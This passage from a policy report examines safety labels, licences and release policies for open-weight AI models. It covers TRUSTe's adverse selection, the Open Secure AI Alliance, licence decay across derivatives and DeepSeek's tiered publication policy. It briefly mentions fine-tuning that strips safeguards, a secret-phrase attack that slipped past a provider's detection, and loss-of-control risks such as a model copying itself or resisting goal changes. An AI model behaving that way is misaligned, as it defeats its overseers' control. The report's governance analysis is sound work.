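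This would save money for a firm that uses Heron unchanged, but the evidence would not apply to a derivative. The specifications also need to include worst-case testing to be of much use in assessing open-weight models. Appia's first members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which have all published open-weight models, but none of the leading Chinese developers.

### A Fairtrade mark for AI

The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) sets out a detailed design for a new label, inspired by the Fairtrade mark. The Forum works on behalf of a partnership that 54 states have endorsed.

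Part of the argument for the label comes from the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers won't pay extra for a good one. Owners of good cars then have less reason to sell, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls. A credible label would let buyers recognise the better product and reward its makers.

The Forum wants the mark to identify AI that serves the public interest. The assessment would first cover the company, including its commitment to human rights, governance, working conditions and environmental impact. It would then cover the AI system's purpose, its treatment of data sources and personal information, independent researchers' access to it, and the public's role in its development. The result would be a pass or fail, which is easy for users to recognise and for governments to cite in purchasing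 rules.

An independent non-profit would own the scheme, with half its representation from the Global South. Companies and governments might have a symbolic role. The Forum worries that they would capture the scheme if they had more power, but it expects a backlash if they have none. Applicants would first assess themselves, partly to learn what they need to improve. An outside body would then decide whether to award the mark. That body would need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products.

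Certified companies would pay a fee to fund the scheme. The Forum suggests encouraging companies to apply through publicity campaigns, legal recognition, and preferences in trade policy and public purchasing. If enough governments bought only certified systems, the voluntary mark would become nearly compulsory for companies that wanted to sell to them.

The design would do little for the safety of open weights. It covers finished systems that people use directly, although the Forum says a separate scheme for the underlying models is possible. It also deliberately leaves out safety, cybersecurity and risk management. The Forum prefers a narrow label, notes that safety practices keep changing, and argues that involving the public in development would already ensure that decisions about risk reflect the public interest. This last reason is weak, because a public panel can help decide how much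 risk is acceptable but can't find out what information about pathogens a model can provide without tests like those on gpt-oss.

The Forum acknowledges that some of the labels it admires have limited reach. Fairtrade remains something of a niche product, and the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies responsible forestry, covers only about 5% of the world's forests. The Journalism Trust Initiative, which certifies news organisations' practices using the same two-step process, had reached more than 1,700 outlets in 100 countries.

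### Do people trust a labelled AI more?

Developers have a commercial reason to earn a label only if customers respond to it. To test whether they do, Scharowski interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 residents of Switzerland who matched the census by age and gender. Each survey respondent picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning. For each use, they rated their trust in the AI and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label and rated the same two uses again, imagining that the AI had received it.

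For high-stakes uses, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness to use the AI rose from 53 to 61. For low-stakes uses, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76. About 81% of participants preferred an AI with a label, but only 55% thought the label addressed their concerns about AI. Some interviewees wanted to know how often the AI was right, and feared that a label without this information would encourage blind trust.

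The survey probably overstates the effect. Everyone rated the same AI before and after hearing about the label, and no comparison group rated an AI twice without seeing the label. Some people may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. The AI systems were also imaginary, so nobody had to rely on one. The foundation behind the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey sample, though independent researchers designed and ran the study.

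*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system, although trust did increase among participants who trusted the seal's issuer. Participants wanted verification more than any other kind of assurance, but they understood verification seals the least.

It therefore matters who awards the label. In Scharowski's survey, 49% of answers named government as the right body, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found more divided views in interviews about AI labels, with some people preferring developers to certify themselves. It also describes a trade-off between keeping a label simple and telling users enough. This trade-off would be especially difficult for an open-weight model, because an accurate label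 has to name the exact files and describe the attacker that the testers imitated.

All of this research is about whether people believe labels. In Scharowski's survey, the ratings rose even though participants had learned nothing about how well the AI worked, so an undeserved label might have raised them just as much.

### How a trust seal attracted the wrong websites

Website privacy seals show what can happen when a label is easy to get. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from the organisation TRUSTe. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

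Edelman compared about half a million of the most popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a separate email address and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered, checked them for spyware, and looked for scams and other hazards. Edelman matched the results with the membership lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, a rival seal with stricter requirements.

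| Group of websites | Sites in the sample | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Most sites with the TRUSTe seal were trustworthy, but sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or email forms. He did this to check whether the gap arose because certified sites tend to be more complex and so have more ways to fail the tests.

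A seal gives users good news only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In the notation of probability, the condition is

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A user who understood these figures should have been slightly more suspicious of a site with the seal.

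A site with a doubtful reputation gains more from a seal than one that customers already trust, so it has a stronger reason to apply. Economists call this adverse selection. A strict assessor would turn such a site away, but TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves, and some of its rules repeated what the law or credit card companies already required. It also earned up to $7,999 a year from each site it certified and nothing from those it rejected. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any required a member to change its practices.

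Edelman suggests that sites kept paying for TRUSTe's seal because many users are slow to learn that a seal is worthless and should be ignored. TRUSTe began with reputable members, and later applicants benefited from the trust those members had earned. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. The comparison is rough, because Edelman had to judge past members by their behaviour at the time of the study.

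TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's findings. It said that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, because certification can improve each site that goes through it and still attract worse sites than average.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged different things. TRUSTe's privacy rules did not forbid sites from sending hundreds of emails a week, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's test while keeping every promise it had made to TRUSTe. Edelman, who disclosed a position on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, which seems likely. The result is therefore best read as evidence that a narrow seal can mislead people about what they care about most. An open-weight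 developer could cause the same confusion by displaying a management or data certificate as though it were a safety rating.

BBBOnLine avoided the problem by examining applicants more thoroughly. Its members looked better than average, though there were too few for the difference to be statistically significant. The thorough examinations also caused delays. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

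A strict scheme might be more manageable for open-weight models than for commercial websites, because there are far fewer important models. RAND's review covered 37 model families over about sixteen months. An assessor could plausibly examine the strongest of these in depth, although worst-case tests are much more expensive than reading a privacy policy.

### Assessing models whose developers did not apply

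Adverse selection depends on developers choosing whether to apply. An assessor can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, much as SiteAdvisor tested websites that had never applied. An independent body could therefore assess every open-weight model above a certain level of ability and publish both the passes and the failures.

Scharowski notes that when a product has no voluntary label, customers can't tell whether it failed the audit or never had one. If an assessor tested all the leading models, a missing pass would mean that the model had failed. A bad result would still come too late to recall the weights.

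An assessment would also need funding, and if developers paid, the assessor would have the same reason to be lenient that TRUSTe had. Fairly Trained charges just $650 in the first year for an organisation with revenue under $100,000 and $6,500 for one with more than $10 million. Paying a team of specialists to spend months trying to make a model dangerous would cost far more than reviewing a written submission, as Fairly Trained does.

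Open-source software has faced this problem for years, since many widely used programs are maintained by volunteers who can't afford audits. The Open Source Security Foundation, which also issued the standard format for signing models, offers them a free Best Practices Badge. Maintainers earn a passing, silver or gold badge by filling in a public questionnaire about their project, including how users can report security flaws, how quickly the project fixes them, and whether it tests new code. Software checks some of the answers, and anyone can read the rest along with the supporting links, but no outside auditor has to approve them.

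A similar questionnaire could suit the volunteer who compressed Heron, who would give the hash of the original model, a description of the changes, and the results of any new tests. Buyers would at least know what the volunteer had and hadn't checked. But a questionnaire would be a poor basis for a safety label on a powerful new model, because the most important answers would depend on expensive tests that readers couldn't confirm by following a link.

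European law offers another way to share the cost. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for products that contain software. Manufacturers must take care when they build open-source components into those products. To help them, the Act allows the European Commission to create voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software. The software's developers, its users or other third parties could carry out the assessment, so a manufacturer that earns money from software written by a volunteer could pay to have it assessed.

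The same approach would work for open weights. Hospitals that wanted to use Heron could jointly hire a laboratory to test one exact version without needing the developer's permission. They would probably pay for tests of accuracy and privacy, since these affect their own patients. They would have less reason to pay for a test of whether a stranger could use Heron to build a weapon. That risk falls on everyone, so the money for that test is more likely to come from the public or a shared fund. Large companies sometimes contribute to such funds. In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source software security from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

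Cost is less of an excuse for the developers of the strongest open-weight models to skip outside tests. Companies such as Amazon and Alibaba can afford them, and even a smaller developer that can train a leading model already spends heavily on computing power.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, the largest recent industry effort on open AI security, in July 2026. It started with 37 members, according to the list in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), and had more than 120 by 4 August, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Its members include publishers of open weights such as Amazon, Mistral, Microsoft and Thinking Machines Lab.

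Members want to give defenders better open tools, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites a break-in at Hugging Face to support this. The hosted AI tools Hugging Face tried to use refused to help analyse the attack because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. This is a good argument for letting defenders have capable open models, but it doesn't help anyone decide which models are safe to publish.

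The launch statement calls for strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and rapid repair of flaws. It doesn't commit members to test a model before publishing its weights, to withhold one that fails, or to let outsiders check their work. Members have mostly offered software, including tools that scan models for weaknesses, restrict what AI agents can do, and record their actions. Many of these tools would help the firm with the homework app, but, like bundled safety classifiers, they are optional for anyone running a downloaded model.

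The Linux Foundation acknowledges that developers lose control of weights after release, but concludes that strengthening the open ecosystem is a better response than restrictions. According to The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation*, Anthropic stayed out of the alliance because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned that people could turn open-weight models into weapons, and he called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models. OpenAI didn't join either. Nvidia's list of founding partners also leaves out Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, so even a binding promise by its members would not have covered the strongest open-weight models.

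One criticism of the alliance is that it has no charter. Nvidia called it a "movement" at the launch and published no rules for members. This criticism became somewhat less pressing on 2 September, when Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, and a single chip company no longer runs it. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the partners presented the move as giving the work a neutral home. But the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still lists aims and ways to contribute without any duties that a member could breach. A charter would not necessarily add such duties, because Linux Foundation charters usually cover voting, membership and intellectual property. A member could follow one and still publish an untested model.

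The alliance's most specific proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes it as a draft system for learning from security incidents, open to public comment since 4 August. Companies would confidentially report AI failures and near misses. SAFE would alert affected organisations, look for recurring causes, and publish advice and tests that others could reuse. It would be independently governed and cover both open and closed models, but it would not rate their safety.

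The draft is inspired by NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others report mistakes in confidence. People are more willing to report a near miss if they don't expect punishment, so it makes sense that SAFE puts learning ahead of blame and enforcement. But this also means SAFE can't vouch for a particular model. A buyer would not know which developers had reported problems, and the draft doesn't assign anyone to certify that they had fixed them. In aviation, confidential reporting supplements the work of regulators, who inspect aircraft and can ground them.

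SAFE could still improve a future label. If several companies reported that the same kind of fine-tuning had disabled a model's safeguards, an assessor could add that attack to its tests. But the reports would come from organisations that chose to take part, and people who misuse a model on their own machines are unlikely to do so.

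## What choices lie between a hosted service and a free download?

A developer without a trustworthy safety label can still limit who gets a model and in what form. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, using systems announced between 2018 and 2022. Outsiders can study a more open system more thoroughly, but its developer has less control over the risks.

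### What the developer gives up at each step

The table divides the range slightly differently than Solaiman does, because fine-tuning on the developer's servers and restrictive licences each change what a developer can do.

| Option | What the developer can see | What it can stop | What it can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use | Any use | Everything, unless the weights leak |
| Hosted access | Accounts, requests and answers | Individual requests or users | It can correct or withdraw the model |
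| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Also the customer's training data and the changed model | Unacceptable training data or versions | It can delete a changed version |
| Gated download | Who applied and who received a copy | New downloads by people it rejects | Nothing already downloaded |
| Download under a restrictive licence | Public derivatives and reported misuse | Some violations, through legal action | Nothing already downloaded |
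| Unrestricted download | Public derivatives and reported misuse | Almost nothing | Nothing already downloaded |

Developers lose the most control when they move from offering fine-tuning on their own servers to offering gated downloads. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a provider can detect an attack made through its own fine-tuning service and revoke the resulting model, but can do neither once the weights are public. Detection can fail, as Qi and colleagues showed with their secret phrase, but OpenAI could have switched off their fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo as soon as it learned of the problem.

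Gating means that the developer chooses who gets access to a hosted service or a download. With a hosted service, the developer can later revoke a user's access. Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloads because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer can't fully monitor whether someone has passed on a password or the weights. Gating still makes access harder for casual users. Policy documents often call such arrangements structured access. NTIA gives the example of a developer that releases the weights to vetted researchers but not to the general public.

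At the free-download end, the developer has no continuing relationship with the user. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a government can run gpt-oss on a classified network cut off from the internet, without negotiating a usage policy with OpenAI. A criminal can also run it privately.

A free download can still be expensive to use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a developer has made a model available and whether people can use it. Their ability to use it depends on resources such as hardware, the technical skill the software demands, and whether the model suits the task, for example by handling the user's language. In early 2025, the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000, and those for DeepSeek v3 cost $256,000. DeepSeek's own hosted service charged $1.10 per million tokens of output.

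These costs give cloud companies some control that the developer has lost. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose owners know who their customers are. But cloud companies have no such control over smaller models that people run on their own computers. Solaiman and colleagues found that a personal computer could run an eight-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model. Easy interfaces also let people with little skill use models, including people who make fake sexual images.

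### Can other kinds of access replace published weights?

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first. It examined whether developers could provide the main benefits of openness in other ways: outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI.

Outside scrutiny is the easiest benefit of a free download to replace. A developer can give auditors a gated download, or offer a research interface that lets trusted people fine-tune the model more freely than ordinary customers can. It can also hire professional attackers to test the model, or pay members of the public who report safety failures. In an early trial of such payments, OpenAI offered $20,000 in prizes and received more than 1,500 submissions about ChatGPT. The submissions revealed few problems that OpenAI's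 own testers had missed, but they showed which attacks people tried most often.

These methods keep much of the expertise that openness attracts, but the experts lose their independence from the developer. A developer might choose a friendly auditor, or steer academic research by deciding what each team may do with the model. Seger and colleagues therefore suggest that a body representing several interests should decide who gets access. A limited interface would still hinder some research, because scientists who study a model's inner workings need nearly complete access to it.

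To speed progress, Seger and colleagues propose plugins, which connect a hosted model to other services. The developer or an auditor could review each plugin before publication. Plugins let outsiders invent new uses, but a hospital that relied on one would still have to send its records to the vendor and would lose the model if the vendor retired it. Gated download solves both problems for approved users. Developers would check each applicant's plans, past activities and funding, as banks check new customers, and put a unique fingerprint in each copy to trace leaks. But the volunteer who compressed Heron might not bother to apply, or might not pass the checks.

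Publishing weights spreads control over how people use and adapt a model, but does less to spread control over the next model, because few groups can afford to train one. To give the public more influence, Seger and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, company boards that the public helps to choose, and government regulation. A citizens' assembly could help decide whether a company should publish Heron, while downloading a model gives people no say in that decision. But neither an assembly nor any of the hosted alternatives would give a ministry a copy that nobody else can switch off.

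*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. This is convincing when comparable weights are already public, since a rejected applicant can download another model, but less so when a model is clearly more dangerous than anything people can download.

### Using the Partnership on AI's guidance

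*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, an online tool from October 2023, offers developers more specific advice. It comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies, academics and civil society groups. The developer chooses one of three types of model and one of four types of release, and the tool then displays a list of practices, with the suggested minimum separate from further recommendations.

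Suppose a small company has built a music generator and wants to publish the weights. It selects "Specialized Narrow Purpose", the category for models with limited abilities, and "Open Access". The minimum practices include looking for new risks, testing for bias and foreseeable misuse, and deciding in advance when the company would not release a model. The company should also publish basic details about the model, such as its architecture and approach to training data, provide a channel for complaints, and pay the people who label its data more than their local living wage.

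Under the recommendations, which go beyond the minimum, the company could also test whether someone can undo the safety features by fine-tuning, publish a licence that prohibits harmful uses, and read public forums for reports of misuse. Making these steps optional is reasonable for a music generator. But the minimum also includes, where relevant, built-in safety features that users can't easily remove, and current methods can't reliably provide them.

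A company with a much more capable model would select "Paradigm-shifting or Frontier". If it also chose "Closed Development", the minimum would include writing a plan for testing before research begins, starting with a small model and checking for risks as it grows, and having internal and external testers attack the model. For a research release, the company would give outside evaluators enough access, computing power and time before deployment. It would also plan how to permanently retire the model, which could work for a demonstration on its own servers but not for weights it had already sent to researchers.

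Developers choose their own category, so the tool's result depends on their honesty and on definitions that are now dated. For example, one sign of a frontier model is that the provider lets it act directly in the real world, which, read literally, would cover many ordinary AI agents in 2026. Developers are supposed to choose the more capable category when in doubt, which helps, but nobody checks the choice. The tool also has no test score that would rule out publication.

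### What adapters, platforms and app builders can do

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* grew out of an April 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub. It lists 15 measures to prevent, detect or respond to harm, and assigns them to model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers.

In Heron's case, the provider is the original developer. It would filter the training data, test the model and decide how to release it. The volunteer, the tutoring company and the hobbyist are adapters, who would test the versions they made and try to preserve Heron's safeguards. Hugging Face is the hosting service, and the firm with the homework app would filter and monitor what pupils do.

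The Partnership uses the example of fake sexual images to show how these duties fit together. A provider can remove harmful pictures from the training data, and providers and adapters can add filters. A hosting service can remove models built specifically to make such images, while an app developer can detect attempts and let users report them. Dividing the work this way is sensible because no single group sees the whole problem, though the Partnership acknowledges that it can also leave some responsibilities with no one.

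Hosting platforms matter most for derivatives, because they can act on public copies that the original developer doesn't know about. They can take reports of abuse, hide a model from search results, delete it or suspend the account that uploaded it. For some models, they could also check the documentation before allowing an upload. The Partnership warns that such checks would slow developers who frequently publish small changes, and might turn a neutral platform into a publisher with greater responsibility for what it hosts.

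A platform's power also depends on the service it provides. A platform that runs a model online can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but one that only stores files can't see what people do with them after downloading. The rules of a platform that only stores files therefore work better against people who upload models, because they need an account, than against people who download them.

### Hosted access first, weights later

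Guidance from the University of California, Berkeley is more definite about the order of release. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts a voluntary NIST risk framework to general-purpose models. It recommends that developers of models near, at or beyond the frontier start with closed or hosted access. They should publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period of testing and use, and if they are confident enough in how they manage the risks. It also recommends the longest and deepest evaluation for models beyond the frontier.

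Barrett and colleagues let developers that plan to publish weights compare their models with other open ones when deciding what counts as the frontier. This makes the advice stricter, because a model that trails the best hosted services may still be the strongest that anyone can download. But they don't say how many months or how much confidence is enough. Their example is xAI, which hosted Grok-1 before publishing it, and they don't know what safety tests the company ran in between.

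A hosted period shows how real customers misuse a model, which laboratory tests may not predict. However, a few months with little misuse may only show that the developer's filters worked, and those filters disappear when the weights are published. The safeguards a developer has to add during the hosted stages are better evidence. According to Seger and colleagues, a developer that needs many should expect misuse after publication, because people with the weights can easily remove the safeguards. Hosted use still can't show what a determined attacker could achieve by fine-tuning the weights, so it doesn't replace worst-case testing.

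Seger and colleagues note that waiting also delays the benefits to users and may let competitors take the developer's customers, unless everyone has to follow the same procedure. Thinking Machines Lab wants the stages to move quickly, so that what defenders learn is still useful when the weights come out. It suggests monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders, and at each step it would "choose the most open option the evidence supports". Under this approach, a developer can hold a model back today and publish it once defences improve.

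### Who can enforce a responsible AI licence?

A developer that publishes a model can still attach conditions. A responsible AI licence, often called a RAIL, lets people use and adapt a model but forbids listed uses. It also requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the same restrictions. BigScience and Hugging Face released the language model BLOOM under a RAIL. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), the restrictions in the licences for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma generally extend to derivatives too.

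Many prominent models carry no restrictions on use. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) lists gpt-oss, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Small and recent Qwent text models among those under Apache 2.0 or MIT licences. Developers can't easily forbid particular uses and still call their models open source. The Partnership on AI warns that restrictions may drive users to more permissive models, even if the restricted ones are safer.

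Suppose Heron's licence forbids surveillance, and a company openly sells a tracking system built on it. Heron's developer could sue the company or ask a platform to remove the derivative. The people being tracked could not enforce the licence, because normally only the rights holder, or someone acting for it, can. The developer might see little reason to pay for a lawsuit that mainly helps strangers. The Partnership suggests that somebody may need to fund enforcement.

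Platforms also need terms they can apply. People can easily disagree about which uses are "harmful", so the Partnership suggests that platforms list the licences they consider clear enough to act on. The developer will probably never find out about someone who uses Heron for surveillance on a private machine. Licences are therefore most useful with companies that have lawyers and something to lose, such as a reputation. The homework firm would probably read and obey the licence if it could find it.

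### How quickly the restrictions disappear

Often the firm would not find it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used tags, model cards and repository names to trace which models came from which, and found just over a million such links. A program then searched the licence texts for bans on harmful uses. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of the restrictions the program flagged, and it found 91% of the restrictions they had identified.

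Xu and colleagues followed 133,812 derivatives of 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions. The share that still displayed a restriction fell by half with every 1.31 steps of derivation. On this curve, the share left after *n* steps is

0.5^(n / 1.31).

The hobbyist's model is three steps from Heron, having been compressed, fine-tuned and merged. Based on the curve, only about 20% of derivatives at that distance would still show the restriction.

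Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public record was clear enough to tell whether restrictions applied. It was clear for 38% of derivatives after one step, rose above 50% at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because the record at that point is clear for fewer than 20% of models. A cut-off of 10% or 30% would move the horizon by at most one step. Missing licence information was the main cause of the decline, though ambiguous records also became more common.

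Merging models adds another problem, because the parent models may have different licence terms. When only some of the parents had restrictions, 6.6% of merged models appeared under a more permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all did. The difference is small, and Xu and colleagues could not fully rule out that the age of the models explains part of it.

Restrictions also disappear when developers build models into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub and found that licences written for AI, which often forbid uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the time. Some of those applications may have a separate licence for their own code while the model's terms still apply, but a user who looks only at the application would not know about those terms.

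Licence restrictions persist better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues studied Python packages built on code under the GPL, a licence that requires people to share their changes on the same terms. On a scale where the GPL scores 1, average strictness fell to 0.42 after two steps and then roughly levelled off. Software packages normally list the packages they depend on in machine-readable form, whereas a fine-tuned model inherits its ancestor's abilities without its licence. This plausibly explains the difference, but the two measurements differ, and a duty to share code is different from a duty to avoid surveillance.

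Platforms could preserve more of this information. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that would give a derivative with no licence information the strictest terms found among its ancestors. The rule made no difference to the seven-step horizon when the platform applied it to fewer than half of such models, because many had no ancestor with clear terms. A second rule required every model to declare a licence and treated a model as restricted if no ancestor's terms were known. When the platform applied this rule to three quarters of the models, the horizon extended to an average of about 20 steps. Part of that gain comes from treating models as restricted by default, which would restrict some models whose developers never asked for it.

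The study covers one platform at one time and excludes repositories with restricted access, so it can't show whether gated models keep their terms better. It also measures only what the public can see, and a restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from the model's page. Xu and colleagues want platforms to keep a register of each model's ancestors and their restrictions, even when later developers don't disclose them. The homework firm could then find out what Heron's licence forbids, but the developer would still have to find violators and take them to court.

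## How do developers' written policies decide whether weights are published?

Licences and platform rules can only influence what people do with weights they already have. A developer has much more control before publication, when it can still withhold the weights, and some developers have written policies for deciding whether to publish. DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy is China's first risk policy for frontier models designed around open-weight release.

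DeepSeek still intends to publish weights. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that the company wants to manage the risks of publishing while keeping the benefits, and that it doesn't regard openness itself as the risk.

### How DeepSeek reaches a decision

DeepSeek offers its models through its own website and API, and as downloads, mostly under the MIT licence. It assesses and approves hosting and publication separately, so a model can be approved for hosting but not for download.

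The assessment covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation includes persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model, for instance because it copies itself, resists changes to its goals or seeks power.

In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Ability and tendency are separate questions because a model that can deceive people may not be inclined to, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Tendency probably matters most for loss of control, because in a cyberattack a person can supply the intention and the model only has to comply.

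DeepSeek's guardrails (the filters and other protections on its servers) don't come with the weights, so a downloaded model's protections can differ from those of the hosted version. The company therefore switches the guardrails off and retests every model it plans to publish.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading hosted models. Suppose that *c* is the new model's capability in one area, *o* is that of the best open-weight model, and *h* is the level of the leading hosted models. The model's tier in that area is

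- L1 if *c* < *o*
- L2 if *o* ≤ *c* < *h*
- L3 if *c* ≥ *h*.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area instead of using an overall ranking. This is sensible because a model with average general ability could still be unusually good at hacking.

DeepSeek can publish an L1 model once it passes the applicable safety tests. L2 and L3 models also need an analysis of how close their remaining risk comes to a red line, which is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its categories of red line from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

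*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions for L2. DeepSeek must apply its protective measures strictly, give priority to those that keep working after release, and complete the tests without guardrails. It must also consider a staged release, though it doesn't have to carry one out, and get explicit approval from its AI ethics committee.

DeepSeek may publish the weights of an L3 model only if the red-line analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and DeepSeek records that margin internally. The committee must also approve these releases.

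For each possible harm, the assessors estimate its severity and likelihood and record how uncertain they are and why. They also record the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk, which should make a series of small increases easier to notice.

The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek keeps the teams that test models separate from those that manage releases.

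DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists the options as pausing the release, switching to a different version of the model, or removing the model's dangerous abilities.

Each published model comes with a model card, which has to state that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy and list the risk areas covered. The card also summarises the results, including any from outside testers, and gives the reasons for the release. After publication, DeepSeek monitors news reports and research about its models and accepts complaints through a contact channel.

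DeepSeek also says that its licence and terms of use will cover the harms identified in the policy, but it is hard to see how this would work for weights released under a licence as permissive as MIT.

### Putting a model through the policy

Suppose DeepSeek has trained an imaginary model called Kestrel and wants to publish its weights. The table uses scores out of 100 to show how the tiers work, although the policy itself has no numerical scale.

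| Area | Kestrel | Best open-weight model | Leading hosted model | Kestrel's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 70 | 80 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 64 | 60 | 75 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 58 | 77 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 60 | L1 |

Kestrel's average score is 59, compared with 58 for the best open-weight model and 73 for the leading hosted model. It has the highest hacking score in the table, which an overall ranking would not have shown.

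DeepSeek first considers whether to host Kestrel on its own service. Its filters block most requests to attack real systems, and it can suspend customers who keep trying, so it approves hosting. This approval doesn't count towards the decision to publish the weights.

For publication, the testers switch off the filters and repeat the tests in all four areas. Kestrel's L1 results need no further analysis. Its L2 result for manipulation requires a red-line analysis, measures that still work after publication, and the committee's approval. Its L3 result for cyberattacks means the analysis must also establish a safety margin.

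All of these abilities are in the same set of weights, so DeepSeek can't publish Kestrel's chemistry abilities without its hacking abilities. The strictest tier in effect governs the whole release. If the analysis finds no safety margin for cyberattacks, good results in the other areas don't offset that.

DeepSeek could then keep Kestrel as a hosted model or publish a less capable version. Removing the hacking ability would be harder, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. DeepSeek would also need to retest the altered model to check whether the removal worked and whether the model now belongs in a lower tier.

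If the analysis finds a margin and the committee approves, DeepSeek can publish Kestrel with a model card. A hospital or security agency could read the company's reasons but might not see the full analysis.

### Can risk creep upward through the tiers?

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other developers have released, so one objection is that many small increases in capability can add up to a large one. The red lines partly address this. An L1 model is weaker than something people can already download, so it can't raise the highest level of open capability. A model that could raise that level is L2 or L3 and needs a red-line analysis. If every developer followed the policy and drew the red lines in the same place, the analysis would limit how far the best open model could advance.

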